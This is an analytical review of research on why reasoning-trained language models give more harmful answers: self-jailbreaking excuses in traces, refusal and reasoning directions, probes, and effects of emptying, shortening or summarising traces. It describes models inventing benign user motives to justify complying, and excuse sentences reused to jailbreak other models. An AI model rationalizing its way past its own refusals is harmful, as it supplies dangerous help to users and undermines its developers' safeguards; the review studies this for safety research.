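In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) examined traces from nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, limited each trace to 500 tokens and had GPT-5 score each answer from 1 to 5. The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the non-reasoning versions.

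These rates are high partly because any answer scoring above 1 counted as harmful, even if it was mostly unhelpful and contained only one useful detail. Not every rate reflects a loss of refusals, since the two distilled DeepSeek models started from base models. Two other models are listed as trained only by RL, but neither shows that RL can remove a finished chat model's refusals, because Nvidia built one on top of a distilled DeepSeek model and Huan and colleagues trained the other from a base model. The s1.1 models give clearer evidence because they started from chat models, and the 7B version gave harmful answers to 80.2% of the requests.

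A typical failed trace starts with a statement that the request is illegal or harmful, followed by a reason to answer anyway. In one trace, about stealing customers' card details, the reason was that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences. Other traces include the reasons that the user is a student or a novelist, that the request is hypothetical, that an answer might have some benefit, or that a legal exception might apply. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the excuses resemble the ones people invent to get past a model's refusals. When the researchers added such sentences from s1.1-7B's traces to harmful requests, the requests also got past the refusals of its parent model and of models from other families.

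The models did not simply copy these excuses from their training data. Yong and Bach found none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", in the 1,000 examples used to train s1.1. They also argue that the models still recognize harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking traces, the models correctly identified the request as harmful, and they labelled 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT requests unsafe when asked only to classify them. The classification result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test contained no harmless requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

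Self-jailbreaking accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, which leaves many failures unexplained. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a higher share in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They sampled 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak, and in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had identified the risk in its reasoning trace before giving the unsafe answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%.

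The two studies define self-jailbreaking differently. Yong and Bach require a sentence that rationalizes the request, while in 57% to 59% of the cases Mao and colleagues counted, the model treated a warning or disclaimer as sufficient and answered anyway. In another 37% to 41%, the model reinterpreted the user's purpose as harmless. Mao and colleagues did not compare the reasoning models with the models they were trained from, so their results show how reasoning models fail but not whether reasoning training caused these failures.

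### What an excuse changes inside the model

Yong and Bach measured two directions in the activations of s1.1-7B to see how the excuses affect the model. Each layer's activations form a list of numbers. Researchers can find a direction by averaging these lists over responses that show some behaviour and subtracting the average over responses that do not. Projecting new activations onto the direction gives a score for how closely they resemble those from responses that show the behaviour.

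One of the two directions represented complying and the other perceiving harm. The researchers computed both from the parent model, using 100 safety-related test questions, such as how to kill a Python process. They used opposing instructions to make the model help or refuse for the first direction, and call the question safe or unsafe for the second.

On harmful requests, s1.1-7B's compliance score was strongly positive, while its parent's was strongly negative. The researchers measured both scores at the last token of the request, before s1.1-7B had written any of its trace, so at least part of the change is in the weights and does not depend on the model writing an excuse in its trace.

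The excuses then add to this effect. Across 102 cases that the researchers had checked by hand, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. When they had the model write a different sentence without an excuse from the same point in the trace, the scores changed by only −0.2 and +0.1. Since everything before the sentence was identical, this is good evidence that the excuse caused the shift.

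It is less certain that the shift causes the harmful answer. When the researchers pushed the activations back towards perceiving harm just after an excuse, the model refused more often. This shows that the direction affects refusals, but the same push might make a model more cautious regardless of why it had complied. An excuse also does not always lead to a harmful answer. After Yong and Bach added a little safety data to the training, about 37% of the repaired model's safe responses still had self-jailbreaking in the trace.

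### Unsafe traces and unsafe answers

Zhao and colleagues tested four of their reasoning models on WildJailbreak's disguised requests and graded the trace and the answer separately. The table gives the share of all responses with each combination of grades.

| Model | Safe trace, safe answer | Safe trace, unsafe answer | Unsafe trace, safe answer | Unsafe trace, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
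| OpenThinker-7B | 0% | 0.95% | 12.45% | 86.60% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 0.15% | 1.40% | 5.65% | 92.80% |
| QwQ-32B | 3.10% | 5.45% | 7.55% | 83.90% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 11.20% | 8.45% | 17.05% | 63.30% |

Every model wrote unsafe traces more often than unsafe answers. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, wrote an unsafe trace for 80% of the requests and an unsafe answer for 72%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that unsafe traces are the main cause of unsafe answers.

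The table supports this better for some models than for others. For R1-Distill-Llama-70B, 79% of unsafe traces led to an unsafe answer, compared with 43% of safe ones. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 92% and 64%. The two OpenThinker models wrote too few safe traces for a useful comparison, and nearly all of those few also led to unsafe answers. Their parent chat models refused only 11% to 13% of the same requests without writing any trace, so a disguise that hides a request's harm from the start could cause both the unsafe trace and the unsafe answer.

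### Opposing directions for reasoning and refusing

Zhu and colleagues looked for a conflict between reasoning and safety in Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, the two small models that gave twice as many harmful answers after the team trained them. They studied directions because two behaviours can share neurons and still correspond to separate directions.

They began with 520 harmful requests. For each one, they gave the parent model a conversation that ended in a fixed refusal and another that ended in compliance, and recorded the activations at the last token. In each layer, the safety direction is the average difference:

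safety direction = average of (activations after refusal − activations after compliance)

The researchers scaled this vector to a length of 1. They computed a reasoning direction similarly, by subtracting the activations for wrong solutions from those for correct ones on four sets of math and science problems.

They compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They first corrected for a general tendency of activations to vary along the same few dimensions. The similarity was negative from layer 10 onwards in the 3B model and from layer 4 onwards in the 7B model. It averaged about −0.13 in both models across the layers that appear most important for refusing, and reached about −0.7 in the last layers of the 7B model. On this account, a change in activations towards better reasoning usually also moves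 them slightly away from refusing.

However, the reasoning direction may partly reflect writing style as well as reasoning. The correct solutions came from reference answers and the wrong ones from the model itself, so the direction could also capture the difference between a textbook style and the model's own.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how far training had moved each model along its safety direction on harmful requests:

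displacement = (activations after training − activations before) · safety direction

A negative value means a move away from refusing. In the 7B model, all the important layers moved away from refusing, by an average of −7.08. In the 3B model, some layers moved toward refusing and others away from it, and the average was close to zero (−0.013), although this model's refusals weakened just as much.

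The paper reports that requests with larger displacements showed larger losses of safety, with correlations of 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B. But moves away from refusing have a negative sign, so a positive correlation with increases in harm would mean that harm tended to increase less for requests that moved further from refusing. The paper does not explain the sign, which makes this result hard to use.

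### Recognition without refusal

Zhu and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests. It was 98% accurate in both models before reasoning training and just as accurate afterwards. Because the test included 300 harmless requests, it is better evidence that the models still recognized harmful requests than a test with harmful requests alone.

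A second probe used the same activations to predict whether the model would refuse or comply. Before the model's reasoning training, the probe did better than always guessing the more common outcome. Afterwards, it did no better than that in any layer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognize harm but no longer act on it.

The models still refused 75% to 80% of the requests. The second probe also had little advantage over simple guessing to lose. In the 3B parent model, always guessing "refuse" was right 91.7% of the time, and the probe was right only 92.3% of the time at the first layer where it beat that figure.

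Another possible reason the second probe failed is that it read the activations at the end of the request, before the model had written anything. A chat model has to decide whether to refuse by then, but a reasoning model can decide later, in the trace.

The models' behaviour fits that explanation. The parents never wrote a reasoning trace in their responses, while the trained 3B model wrote one for 46% of the HEx-PHI requests and the trained 7B for 60%. The rates of harmful answers were very different with and without a trace:

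| Model after training | Harmful answers with a trace | Harmful answers without a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 4.2% |

About two thirds of the harmful responses that included a reasoning trace mentioned safety or ethics in the trace, and over 90% presented the answer as help for the user, a pattern that closely resembles self-jailbreaking.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of thinking, though, because the model determined which requests received a trace. When they wrote no trace, the trained models were safer than their parents had been across all requests (10% and 13% harmful). They probably refused the most obviously dangerous requests immediately and wrote traces for the more ambiguous ones, where a harmful answer was more likely anyway.

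### Models that the training did not harm

The table compares the two damaged models with Zhu and colleagues' attempts to reproduce the effect elsewhere. It shows the share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI and the GPQA score, before and after training.

| Model | Training data | Harmful answers | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Distilled traces | 10.00% → 20.33% | 29.69 → 28.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Distilled traces | 13.33% → 25.33% | 33.26 → 35.71 |
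| Qwen2.5-3B | MetaMathQA | 10.00% → 12.67% | 29.69 → 24.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Distilled traces | 12.67% → 5.00% | 28.79 → 28.79 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Distilled traces | 34.00% → 30.67% | 41.52 → 18.97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, first run | Distilled traces | 7.00% → 6.33% | 38.39 → 46.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, second run | Distilled traces | 7.00% → 4.67% | 38.39 → 44.20 |

Only the first two rows met the researchers' criterion for reasoning-induced misalignment. Dropping its requirement that reasoning hold up would change little, because harmful answers fell in four of the other five runs and rose by only 2.67 points in the fifth. This seriously limits the opposing-directions account, which comes from two models of the same family. The researchers did not test whether the unharmed models have the same geometry. If they do, opposing directions are not enough to cause the loss.

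Yan and colleagues found similarly uneven results. Training on GSM8K changed the share of harmful responses by less than half a percentage point in four of their eight models.

The 14B Qwen model's results suggest that the difference may lie in whether a model writes its own reasoning traces. After training on the same kind of traces as the smaller models, it wrote one for only one in 300 harmful requests. Its GPQA score still rose, and the second probe predicted its refusals slightly better than before. The MetaMathQA solutions also contain no thinking markers, and training on them did little damage to the 3B model.

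Reasoning data may weaken refusals mainly when a model learns to write a trace before it answers harmful requests, but traces alone are not enough to do this. When Zhu and colleagues trained the 3B model with a penalty on movement along the safety direction, it wrote a trace for every harmful request but gave no more harmful answers than its parent model.

### Where the refusal fails

Most of this evidence suggests that reasoning training weakens refusal more than it weakens recognition of harm, though it may weaken both. Yan and colleagues found that training on GSM8K made harmful and harmless requests harder to separate in Qwen3-4B's activations, and Zhu and colleagues' 3B model lost 11 points on a test of safety knowledge.

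The explanations based on shared neurons and safety directions attribute weaker refusals to the changed weights, while the one based on excuses attributes them to the reasoning trace. In s1.1-7B, both the weights and the trace seem to matter, because the compliance score was already high at the end of the request and rose further with each excuse.

Researchers also disagree about when a reasoning model's answer is determined. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that in distilled models, small differences in the first sentence of the trace can fully determine whether the model refuses. Different models distilled from the same teacher showed the same patterns, so these may come partly from the teacher's style. Removing the refusal direction from the models' activations led to more harmful answers, but less reliably than in chat models, and it also damaged general ability.

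By contrast, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to show that the signal for refusing stayed about as high as in well-aligned models through most of the trace, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Cutting the trace short made the drop smaller and the model refuse more often. The drop was small or absent in a Phi model and in the thinking version of Qwen3, which is further evidence that the problem does not affect every reasoning model. A drop this late is hard to reconcile with excuses weakening the signal sentence by sentence, although the researchers studied different models and measured slightly different things.

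If a model keeps its ability to refuse after reasoning training, a little retraining should restore its refusals. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) describes reasoning training as masking safety behaviour, and reports that a small amount of retraining reduced harmful answers to nearly 0% on two sets of harmful requests. But this doesn't prove that the ability survived, because the retraining could have taught the model to refuse afresh. Emptying or shortening the reasoning trace is a more direct test. It leaves the weights unchanged, so any refusals that return must come from an ability the model already had.

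## What is gained and lost when a model is made to think less?

To see whether refusals return without a reasoning trace, Zhao and colleagues emptied the traces of five of the models they had tested, and also tried shortening them. With an empty trace, all five models refused more harmful requests, but four lost 14 to 30 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. Replacing the trace with a summary raised half of the general-ability scores and lowered the rest.

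### Four changes to the trace

The researchers changed the text between the request and the answer in four ways:

- Zero-Thinking: they left the trace empty.
- Less-Thinking: they cut the model's original trace after 10%, 20%, 50%, 60%, 80% or 90% of its length, and the model answered from what was left.
- Summary-Thinking: GPT-4o condensed the finished trace, and the model answered from the condensed version.
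- Summary-Thinking-Plus: they put the first sentence of the original trace in front of GPT-4o's summary.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to turn a deodorant can into a flamethrower. In the original trace, the model calls the idea dangerous, speculates about the user's age and decides to refuse. It then writes "Wait, maybe there's a way they could modify the can" before returning to the risk of explosion. GPT-4o's short, one-paragraph summary leaves out these second thoughts. It lists the dangers and concludes that the right response is to refuse and suggest something safer.

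The table shows the results for four of the models, in percent. It leaves out the Less-Thinking results because Zhao and colleagues show them only as curves.

| Model and mode | MMLU-Pro | LiveBench | IFEval | StrongREJECT refusals | WildJailbreak refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, full trace | 43.77 | 33.72 | 37.34 | 49.38 | 4.90 |
| Zero-Thinking | 48.38 | 30.56 | 42.33 | 64.79 | 11.15 |
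| Summary-Thinking | 69.61 | 44.16 | 54.16 | 53.96 | 4.70 |
| Summary-Thinking-Plus | 69.92 | 44.23 | 54.34 | 52.29 | 4.75 |
| OpenThinker-32B, full trace | 58.13 | 45.47 | 54.16 | 46.04 | 5.80 |
| Zero-Thinking | 44.43 | 19.43 | 37.34 | 88.54 | 9.40 |
| Summary-Thinking | 60.44 | 28.19 | 47.87 | 65.00 | 6.00 |
| Summary-Thinking-Plus | 60.52 | 28.77 | 45.66 | 52.29 | 6.40 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, full trace | 71.57 | 54.00 | 75.60 | 89.17 | 28.25 |
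| Zero-Thinking | 41.17 | 38.91 | 63.22 | 99.17 | 89.10 |
| Summary-Thinking | 63.06 | 48.58 | 70.79 | 93.54 | 31.00 |
| Summary-Thinking-Plus | 66.92 | 51.54 | 73.75 | 92.29 | 25.60 |
| QwQ-32B, full trace | 72.94 | 68.64 | 75.60 | 95.00 | 10.65 |
| Zero-Thinking | 48.24 | 51.58 | 64.51 | 98.33 | 59.65 |
| Summary-Thinking | 76.07 | 66.64 | 77.26 | 93.33 | 11.60 |
| Summary-Thinking-Plus | 76.18 | 68.44 | 78.92 | 95.00 | 12.35 |

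### Refusals gained, answers lost

QwQ-32B shows the tradeoff most clearly. When it answers without a reasoning trace, its refusal rate on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests rises from 10.65% to 59.65%, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro's knowledge questions falls from 72.94% to 48.24%. Its refusal rate on StrongREJECT's plain requests could rise by at most 5 points, because it already refused 95% of them with a full trace.

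R1-Distill-Llama-70B gains even more on WildJailbreak (from 28.25% to 89.10%) and loses even more on MMLU-Pro (from 71.57 to 41.17). The two 32B distilled models gain little on the disguised requests, few of which their chat parent had refused.

A reasoning model given an empty trace can score far below the chat model it was trained from. On MMLU-Pro, OpenThinker-32B scored 44.43 in Zero-Thinking, while its parent scored 67.07 without any trace. R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 41.17, and its parent scored 70.54. These gaps appeared even though the test used a chain-of-thought format, which lets a model reason in its visible answer. The reasoning models seem to have become dependent on the trace, or at least to answer badly when it is empty.

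The results also don't measure over-refusal. R1-Distill-Llama-70B now refuses over four times as many disguised requests as its parent model, but it may have started refusing anything that resembles a role-play.

### How many of the lost refusals return?

For the distilled models, the parents' scores make it possible to work out how much of the loss on StrongREJECT an empty trace reverses:

share recovered = (refusals with empty trace − refusals with full trace) ÷ (parent's refusals − refusals with full trace)

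For s1.1-32B, this is (64.79 − 49.38) ÷ (95.00 − 49.38) = 15.41 ÷ 45.62, or about 34%.

| Model | Parent | Full trace | Zero-Thinking | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 95.00 | 49.38 | 64.79 | 34% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.21 | 37.29 | 79.79 | 73% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.00 | 46.04 | 88.54 | 87% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.63 | 89.17 | 99.17 | 155% |

On the simplest interpretation, the remaining loss comes from changed weights. This accounts for about two thirds of the total loss for s1.1-32B, but only about an eighth for OpenThinker-32B. Yong and Bach provide some independent support, having found that activations in the smaller s1.1-7B leaned towards compliance before the model wrote any trace.

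There is also direct evidence that the reasoning trace affects whether a model refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, four reasoning models each wrote five traces for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each trace. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same trace. In GPT-OSS-20B, the trace almost completely determined whether the model refused. However, the experiment can't show how many refusals a model lost compared with its parent.

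Still, the percentages in the table do not cleanly separate the effects of the weights from those of the trace. The figure for R1-Distill-Llama-70B is 155%, and a model cannot recover more than it lost, so an empty trace must do something besides remove the harm that thinking does. It may actively encourage refusals in some models, since the refusal-supporting attention heads that Yan and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B focus on the empty trace. The scoring may add to the effect, because StrongREJECT counts useless answers as refusals and Zero-Thinking made most of these models worse at answering questions.

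The refusals that return when a model thinks less don't necessarily come from its parent model either. Jiang and colleagues emptied the reasoning traces of DeepSeek's six distilled models, and Llama Guard then rated at least 95% of their StrongREJECT responses safe. Five of the six were not trained from a chat model, so they had no earlier refusals to recover. They must have either learned to refuse from DeepSeek's distillation data or given answers too poor to be harmful.

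The estimate for s1.1-32B could also be wrong in the other direction, because an empty trace does not guarantee that a model stops reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned thinking off in six models, or set it as low as possible where they could not turn it off. They had GPT-5.5 check whether the text before the final answer contained a real step of reasoning. It did in 5.15% of responses to yes-or-no questions, 45.57% of responses to multiple-choice questions and 99.69% of responses to mathematics problems without answer options. When the researchers told the models to give only the final answer, the share for those mathematics problems fell to 62.00%, and average accuracy on them fell by about 15 points.

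s1.1-32B may have carried on reasoning in its visible answers. That would explain why emptying its trace restored so few refusals, and also why it was the only one of the five models whose MMLU-Pro score did not fall. In that case, the missing two thirds would overstate the damage to its weights. Reading its Zero-Thinking answers would be an easy way to check. A more thorough experiment would also give s1.1-32B's traces to the parent model, to see how often the old weights comply after the new reasoning.

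### Do summaries help?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that summaries consistently make reasoning models more helpful, but their results vary by model. s1.1-32B improved on all four general tests (MMLU-Pro, LiveBench, IFEval and MT-Bench), and its MMLU-Pro score rose from 43.77 to 69.61, slightly above its parent model's. QwQ-32B improved on three of the four. OpenThinker-7B, OpenThinker-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B each improved on only one. OpenThinker-32B's IFEval score fell from 54.16 to 47.87 and its LiveBench score from 45.47 to 28.19.

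The paper's headline figures for instruction following are also too high, at least for s1.1-32B. It reports that summaries raised IFEval scores by 59.74% for s1.1-32B and 4.44% for QwQ-32B, but those percentages match the two models' MMLU-Pro gains under Summary-Thinking-Plus. The IFEval score of s1.1-32B rose by about 45% and was still 23 points below its parent's.

GPT-4o might have supplied some of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues gave it the question along with the trace and asked for a more concise version of the reasoning, so it could have corrected mistakes. It probably didn't do this often. If it had, OpenThinker-7B should have gained a lot too, since its MMLU-Pro score with full traces was even lower than s1.1-32B's, but summaries raised its score by less than 4 points. More likely, s1.1-32B's traces often contained what it needed for the right answer, and the model failed to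 use it.

Why it failed is less certain. Zhao and colleagues found that the summaries contained much less self-reflection, such as doubting and rechecking earlier steps, than its original traces. They suggest that this is a key reason for the gains. But a summary also removes repetition and replaces the model's wording with GPT-4o's. Deleting only the self-reflection from the original traces would test the explanation. OpenThinker-32B may have needed exact details that the short summaries left out, since LiveBench includes tasks such as reformatting tables.

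Adding the first sentence of the original trace to the summary improved 16 of the 20 general ability scores, although many of the gains were tiny. But it made safety worse. Plain summaries had raised OpenThinker-7B's refusals on StrongREJECT from 37.29% to 50.83%, and the added sentence lowered them to 37.50%. OpenThinker-32B's refusals fell from 65.00% to 52.29%, losing about two thirds of the gain from plain summaries.

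An experiment in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* suggests that the first sentence of a reasoning trace can strongly affect whether a model refuses. The researchers fixed the first sentence of a distilled Llama model's trace on a request about identity theft, then let the model continue 15 times. They scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The average was 0.98 when the opening had the model itself trying to work out how someone might commit the crime, and 0.00 when it said that someone was asking about the crime. Similar wording did not always lead to compliance, since another opening with "I'm trying to figure out" averaged only 0.18. The researchers chose this request from prompts where the trace clearly decided the outcome, so the effect will usually be weaker. But if OpenThinker's opening sentences have similar effects, putting them back would undo much of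 the summary's benefit.

### Do longer traces cause failures?

The mixed IFEval figures on trace length come from a wider comparison, in which Zhao and colleagues tested five models on IFEval, MT-Bench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. In 17 of the 20 model-benchmark pairs, the reasoning model's traces were longer on the requests where it did worse than a chat model. The researchers suggest from this that overlong reasoning may harm general ability.

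The three exceptions are OpenThinker-7B on IFEval and WildJailbreak, and OpenThinker-32B on IFEval. Some of the other differences are small. On WildJailbreak, for example, OpenThinker-32B's traces averaged 2,055 tokens where it did worse and 2,001 where it did better. Four of the 17 come from QwQ-32B, but the paper lists no parent for that model, so it is unclear which model it was compared with.

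As with the MathIF results, question difficulty may cause both the failures and the long traces. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of difficulty and length by having two small reasoning models answer each mathematics question ten times. On a set of competition problems, wrong answers averaged over 6,000 tokens and correct ones under 3,000. The researchers attribute much of this gap to harder questions. When they ranked the ten answers to each question by length, which holds difficulty constant, accuracy was highest among the shortest four and declined after that.

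So difficulty does not explain everything. *ShorterBetter* (2025) reports the remaining gap in length for two of DeepSeek's distilled models, on problems that they solved in some attempts but not others. Wrong answers were longer than correct answers to the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5B model and 5,910 for the 7B. Even this doesn't show that length causes mistakes, because a model that has made a mistake may keep writing when it can't find an answer. Token limits can also create such a pattern. Su and colleagues stopped responses at about 8,000 tokens, so some of their longest answers may have been wrong only because they were unfinished.

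Answer length may also matter for only some questions. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sampled answers to mathematics questions from three Qwen3 models. On questions that a model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy was highest near the average length of its correct answers and lower for much shorter or longer ones. Length made little difference on questions that the model nearly always or almost never solved. The peak falls near the average partly because the researchers measured every length relative to the correct answers to the same question.

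With harmful requests, the outcome can affect the length of the trace, because a model that decides to refuse can stop thinking almost at once, while one that decides to help still has to plan its answer. On StrongREJECT, QwQ-32B's traces averaged 476 tokens where it did better and 1,181 where it did worse, which is consistent with compliance making traces longer.

Changing the length of a trace directly is a better test. Zhao and colleagues did this with Less-Thinking, and the full trace was generally not the best choice. But the best fraction varied between tests, and they identified it after seeing the results. With several fractions to choose from, one will often beat the full trace by chance. The models also had to write a new answer each time. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) points out that this extra step can change whether an answer is correct, so it compares answers from shortened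 traces with new answers from the full trace. On three sets of programming tasks, keeping only the first half made no significant difference for any of four reasoning models. Much of the second half was apparently unnecessary, but it did no detectable harm.

Making traces longer sometimes improves safety. Jiang and colleagues forced DeepSeek's six distilled models to keep thinking by blocking the end-of-thinking marker up to ten times or until the trace reached 10,000 tokens. All six became safer on both StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. For the 70B model, the share of safe responses to StrongREJECT rose from 55.3% to 86.9%. Jiang and colleagues had also found, much as Zhao and colleagues did, that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones, but the forced-thinking result suggests that length itself was not the cause. They suggest that the extra thinking gave the models a chance to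 reconsider. Forced thinking had made a small model worse at following formatting rules, so the effect of extra thinking seems to depend on the task.

### Why these modes are not an adaptive system

The approach that Zhao and colleagues call adaptive reasoning does not adjust the amount of thinking to each request. They applied each mode to a whole benchmark and compared the averages. Only Zero-Thinking reduces the computation needed for a response. The cutoff in Less-Thinking depends on the length of the original trace, and both kinds of summary require a finished trace and a second model to condense it. The modes are more useful for diagnosis, because they show which failures change when the trace changes but the weights stay the same.

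A good method for choosing the thinking mode could combine the safety of one mode with the general ability of another. If someone labelled every request as harmful or harmless in advance, QwQ-32B could use Zero-Thinking for the harmful ones and Summary-Thinking-Plus for the rest. It would then refuse 59.65% of WildJailbreak prompts and score 76.18 on MMLU-Pro. A real system has to choose from the request alone, and jailbreak writers try to make harmful requests look harmless.

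Suppose a system chooses between a full trace and an empty one. It sends a share h of the disguised harmful requests and a share b of the ordinary questions to Zero-Thinking. If the requests it picks are typical of their kind, QwQ-32B's results would be:

WildJailbreak refusals = 10.65 + 49.00 × h

MMLU-Pro score = 72.94 − 24.70 × b

With h at 80% and b at 10%, the model would refuse about 50% of the disguised requests and score about 70 on MMLU-Pro. If the disguises lowered h to 20%, it would refuse only about 20% of them.

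## Does thinking always make a model less safe?

Turning thinking off for suspicious requests protects people only if thinking makes the model less safe. Thinking did make Zhao and colleagues' models less safe, but most of them had never learned to answer with an empty reasoning trace. Hybrid models, which are trained to answer with or without thinking, allow a fairer test. Thinking made harmful answers more common in most such tests of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but mostly made them less common in some other models, including several of Anthropic's Claude models.

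### The same Qwen3 models with thinking on and off

Yan and colleagues gave four Qwen3 models the harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, with thinking on and off. GPT-4.1 judged the responses, as it had in their training experiments. Thinking raised the share of harmful responses in all four models and tripled it in Qwen3-32B.

Mao and colleagues ran a similar test on three Qwen3 models, using 2,000 of WildJailbreak's disguised requests and Llama Guard as the judge. As one would expect with disguised requests, harmful answers were more common than in the earlier test, both with and without thinking. Thinking again increased the share of harmful answers in every model, with the smallest rise in Qwen3-14B, from 32.3% to 35.6%.

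Li and colleagues' *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, which ranked three reasoning models as the safest of 32, also compared models with thinking off and on. It tested four hybrid models on SorryBench, a large collection of harmful requests, and graded the trace and the answer separately. The table gives the share of harmful responses, with thinking off and then on, for the two models that appear in all three studies.

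| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, HEx-PHI | 9.76% → 15.72% | 7.63% → 23.12% |
| Mao and colleagues, WildJailbreak | 35.4% → 41.4% | 30.9% → 41.5% |
| Li and colleagues, SorryBench, answer only | 8.79% → 11.48% | 7.03% → 13.30% |
| Li and colleagues, SorryBench, trace or answer | 8.79% → 15.63% | 7.03% → 21.88% |

Qwen3-8B's share of harmful responses rose by 6 points in each of the first two tests, although the tests used different prompts and judges. On SorryBench, 9.30% of responses across the four hybrid models were harmful with thinking off. With thinking on, 16.31% contained something harmful in the trace or the answer, but only 10.79% had a harmful answer. A user who sees only answers would therefore not see most of the average increase.

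The model families in that average also differed. The three Qwen3 models gave more harmful answers when they thought, but GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Z.ai, gave fewer (9.12% with thinking, 14.92% without).

### How much the switch changes

Turning thinking off does not always stop a hybrid model from reasoning, as Lei and colleagues' tests also showed. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the non-thinking mode of released hybrid models as "a softened form of thinking", because answers in that mode are longer than an ordinary chat model's and contain more second thoughts. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per AIME problem with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with thinking on.

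Yan and colleagues' results also suggest that turning thinking on or off can change how often a model refuses even when it barely changes how well the model reasons. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 41.67% of their AIME problems with thinking off and 42.11% with thinking on, probably because it worked the problems out in its visible answers when thinking was off. Yet its rate of harmful responses on HEx-PHI nearly doubled with thinking on, from 7.41% to 14.10%. One possible reason is that the empty trace encourages refusals, as the results on Qwen3-4B's attention heads suggested.

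The effect can also disappear on other prompts. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared the two modes in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and the share of requests each model declined changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. That includes Qwen3-32B, whose harmful answers tripled on HEx-PHI. The main change was in how Qwen3-32B declined. Refusals without a reason fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, while refusals on ethical grounds rose from 75.4% to 82.9%.

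### A benchmark where thinking helped

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that whether thinking made a model more or less safe depended on the model's size. It reports results for the Qwen3 series on 1,128 harmful requests, spread evenly over six subjects and three levels of risk. GPT-4o gave each answer two scores from 0 to 3, one for risk and one for how easily someone could carry it out. A search for set phrases detected refusals.

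Thinking made both the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, and the largest, Qwen3-235B, riskier. It made the mid-sized models safer, with less risky answers, less practical detail and more refusals. Gao and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a capable enough model recognize bad intent, but that the largest model has an "always-help" tendency and treats harmful goals as reasonable assumptions.

If the mid-sized group includes Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, as the sizes imply, this contradicts the three studies above. The prompts may explain part of the conflict. HEx-PHI contains only requests that AI companies' policies prohibit, while a third of SafeRBench's requests are low-risk and lack actionable detail. A model that thinks may find a harmless way to answer many of these.

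The scoring also differs, and an average risk rating can fall while the number of risky answers rises. In a hypothetical example where refusals score 0, a model with thinking off refuses eight requests out of ten and gives two answers rated 3, for an average of 0.6. With thinking on, it refuses six and gives four answers rated 1, so the average falls to 0.4 even though the number of risky answers doubles.

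This can't be the whole explanation, because the mid-sized models also refused more often in SafeRBench. But the refusal measure also has a weakness, because it relies on a phrase search. A similar search often disagreed with human labels when Jiang and colleagues checked it, and thinking can change the wording of a refusal without changing the decision.

The two tests also differ greatly in how strict or difficult they are. In SafeRBench, Qwen3-32B with thinking on scored 4.29 out of 100 for answer risk. If that score is the average rating as a share of the maximum, at most 13% of its answers carried any risk. Yan and colleagues counted 23% of its answers as harmful. Grading one set of answers by both methods would show how much of the conflict comes from the scoring.

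The reversal at the largest size is weaker evidence because it was seen in only one model. Li and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and safety among their 32 models, so the 235B model's behaviour may be due more to its particular training than to its size.

### How early a model settles on refusing

None of these on-and-off comparisons measured over-refusal, so they can't show whether thinking worsens a model's judgement or only makes it more willing to answer everything. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, measured both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. They tested four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model received 2,500 harmful requests, mostly from WildJailbreak, and 2,885 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Four safety classifiers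 judged whether each final answer was a refusal.

The researchers first tested how early they could predict whether a model would refuse a request. They trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning trace, before the model had written any visible reasoning. Given one request the model refused and one it complied with, the probe scored the refused one higher 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The first word itself predicted almost nothing. The signal was weak through most of the user's request and rose sharply near the end of the input.

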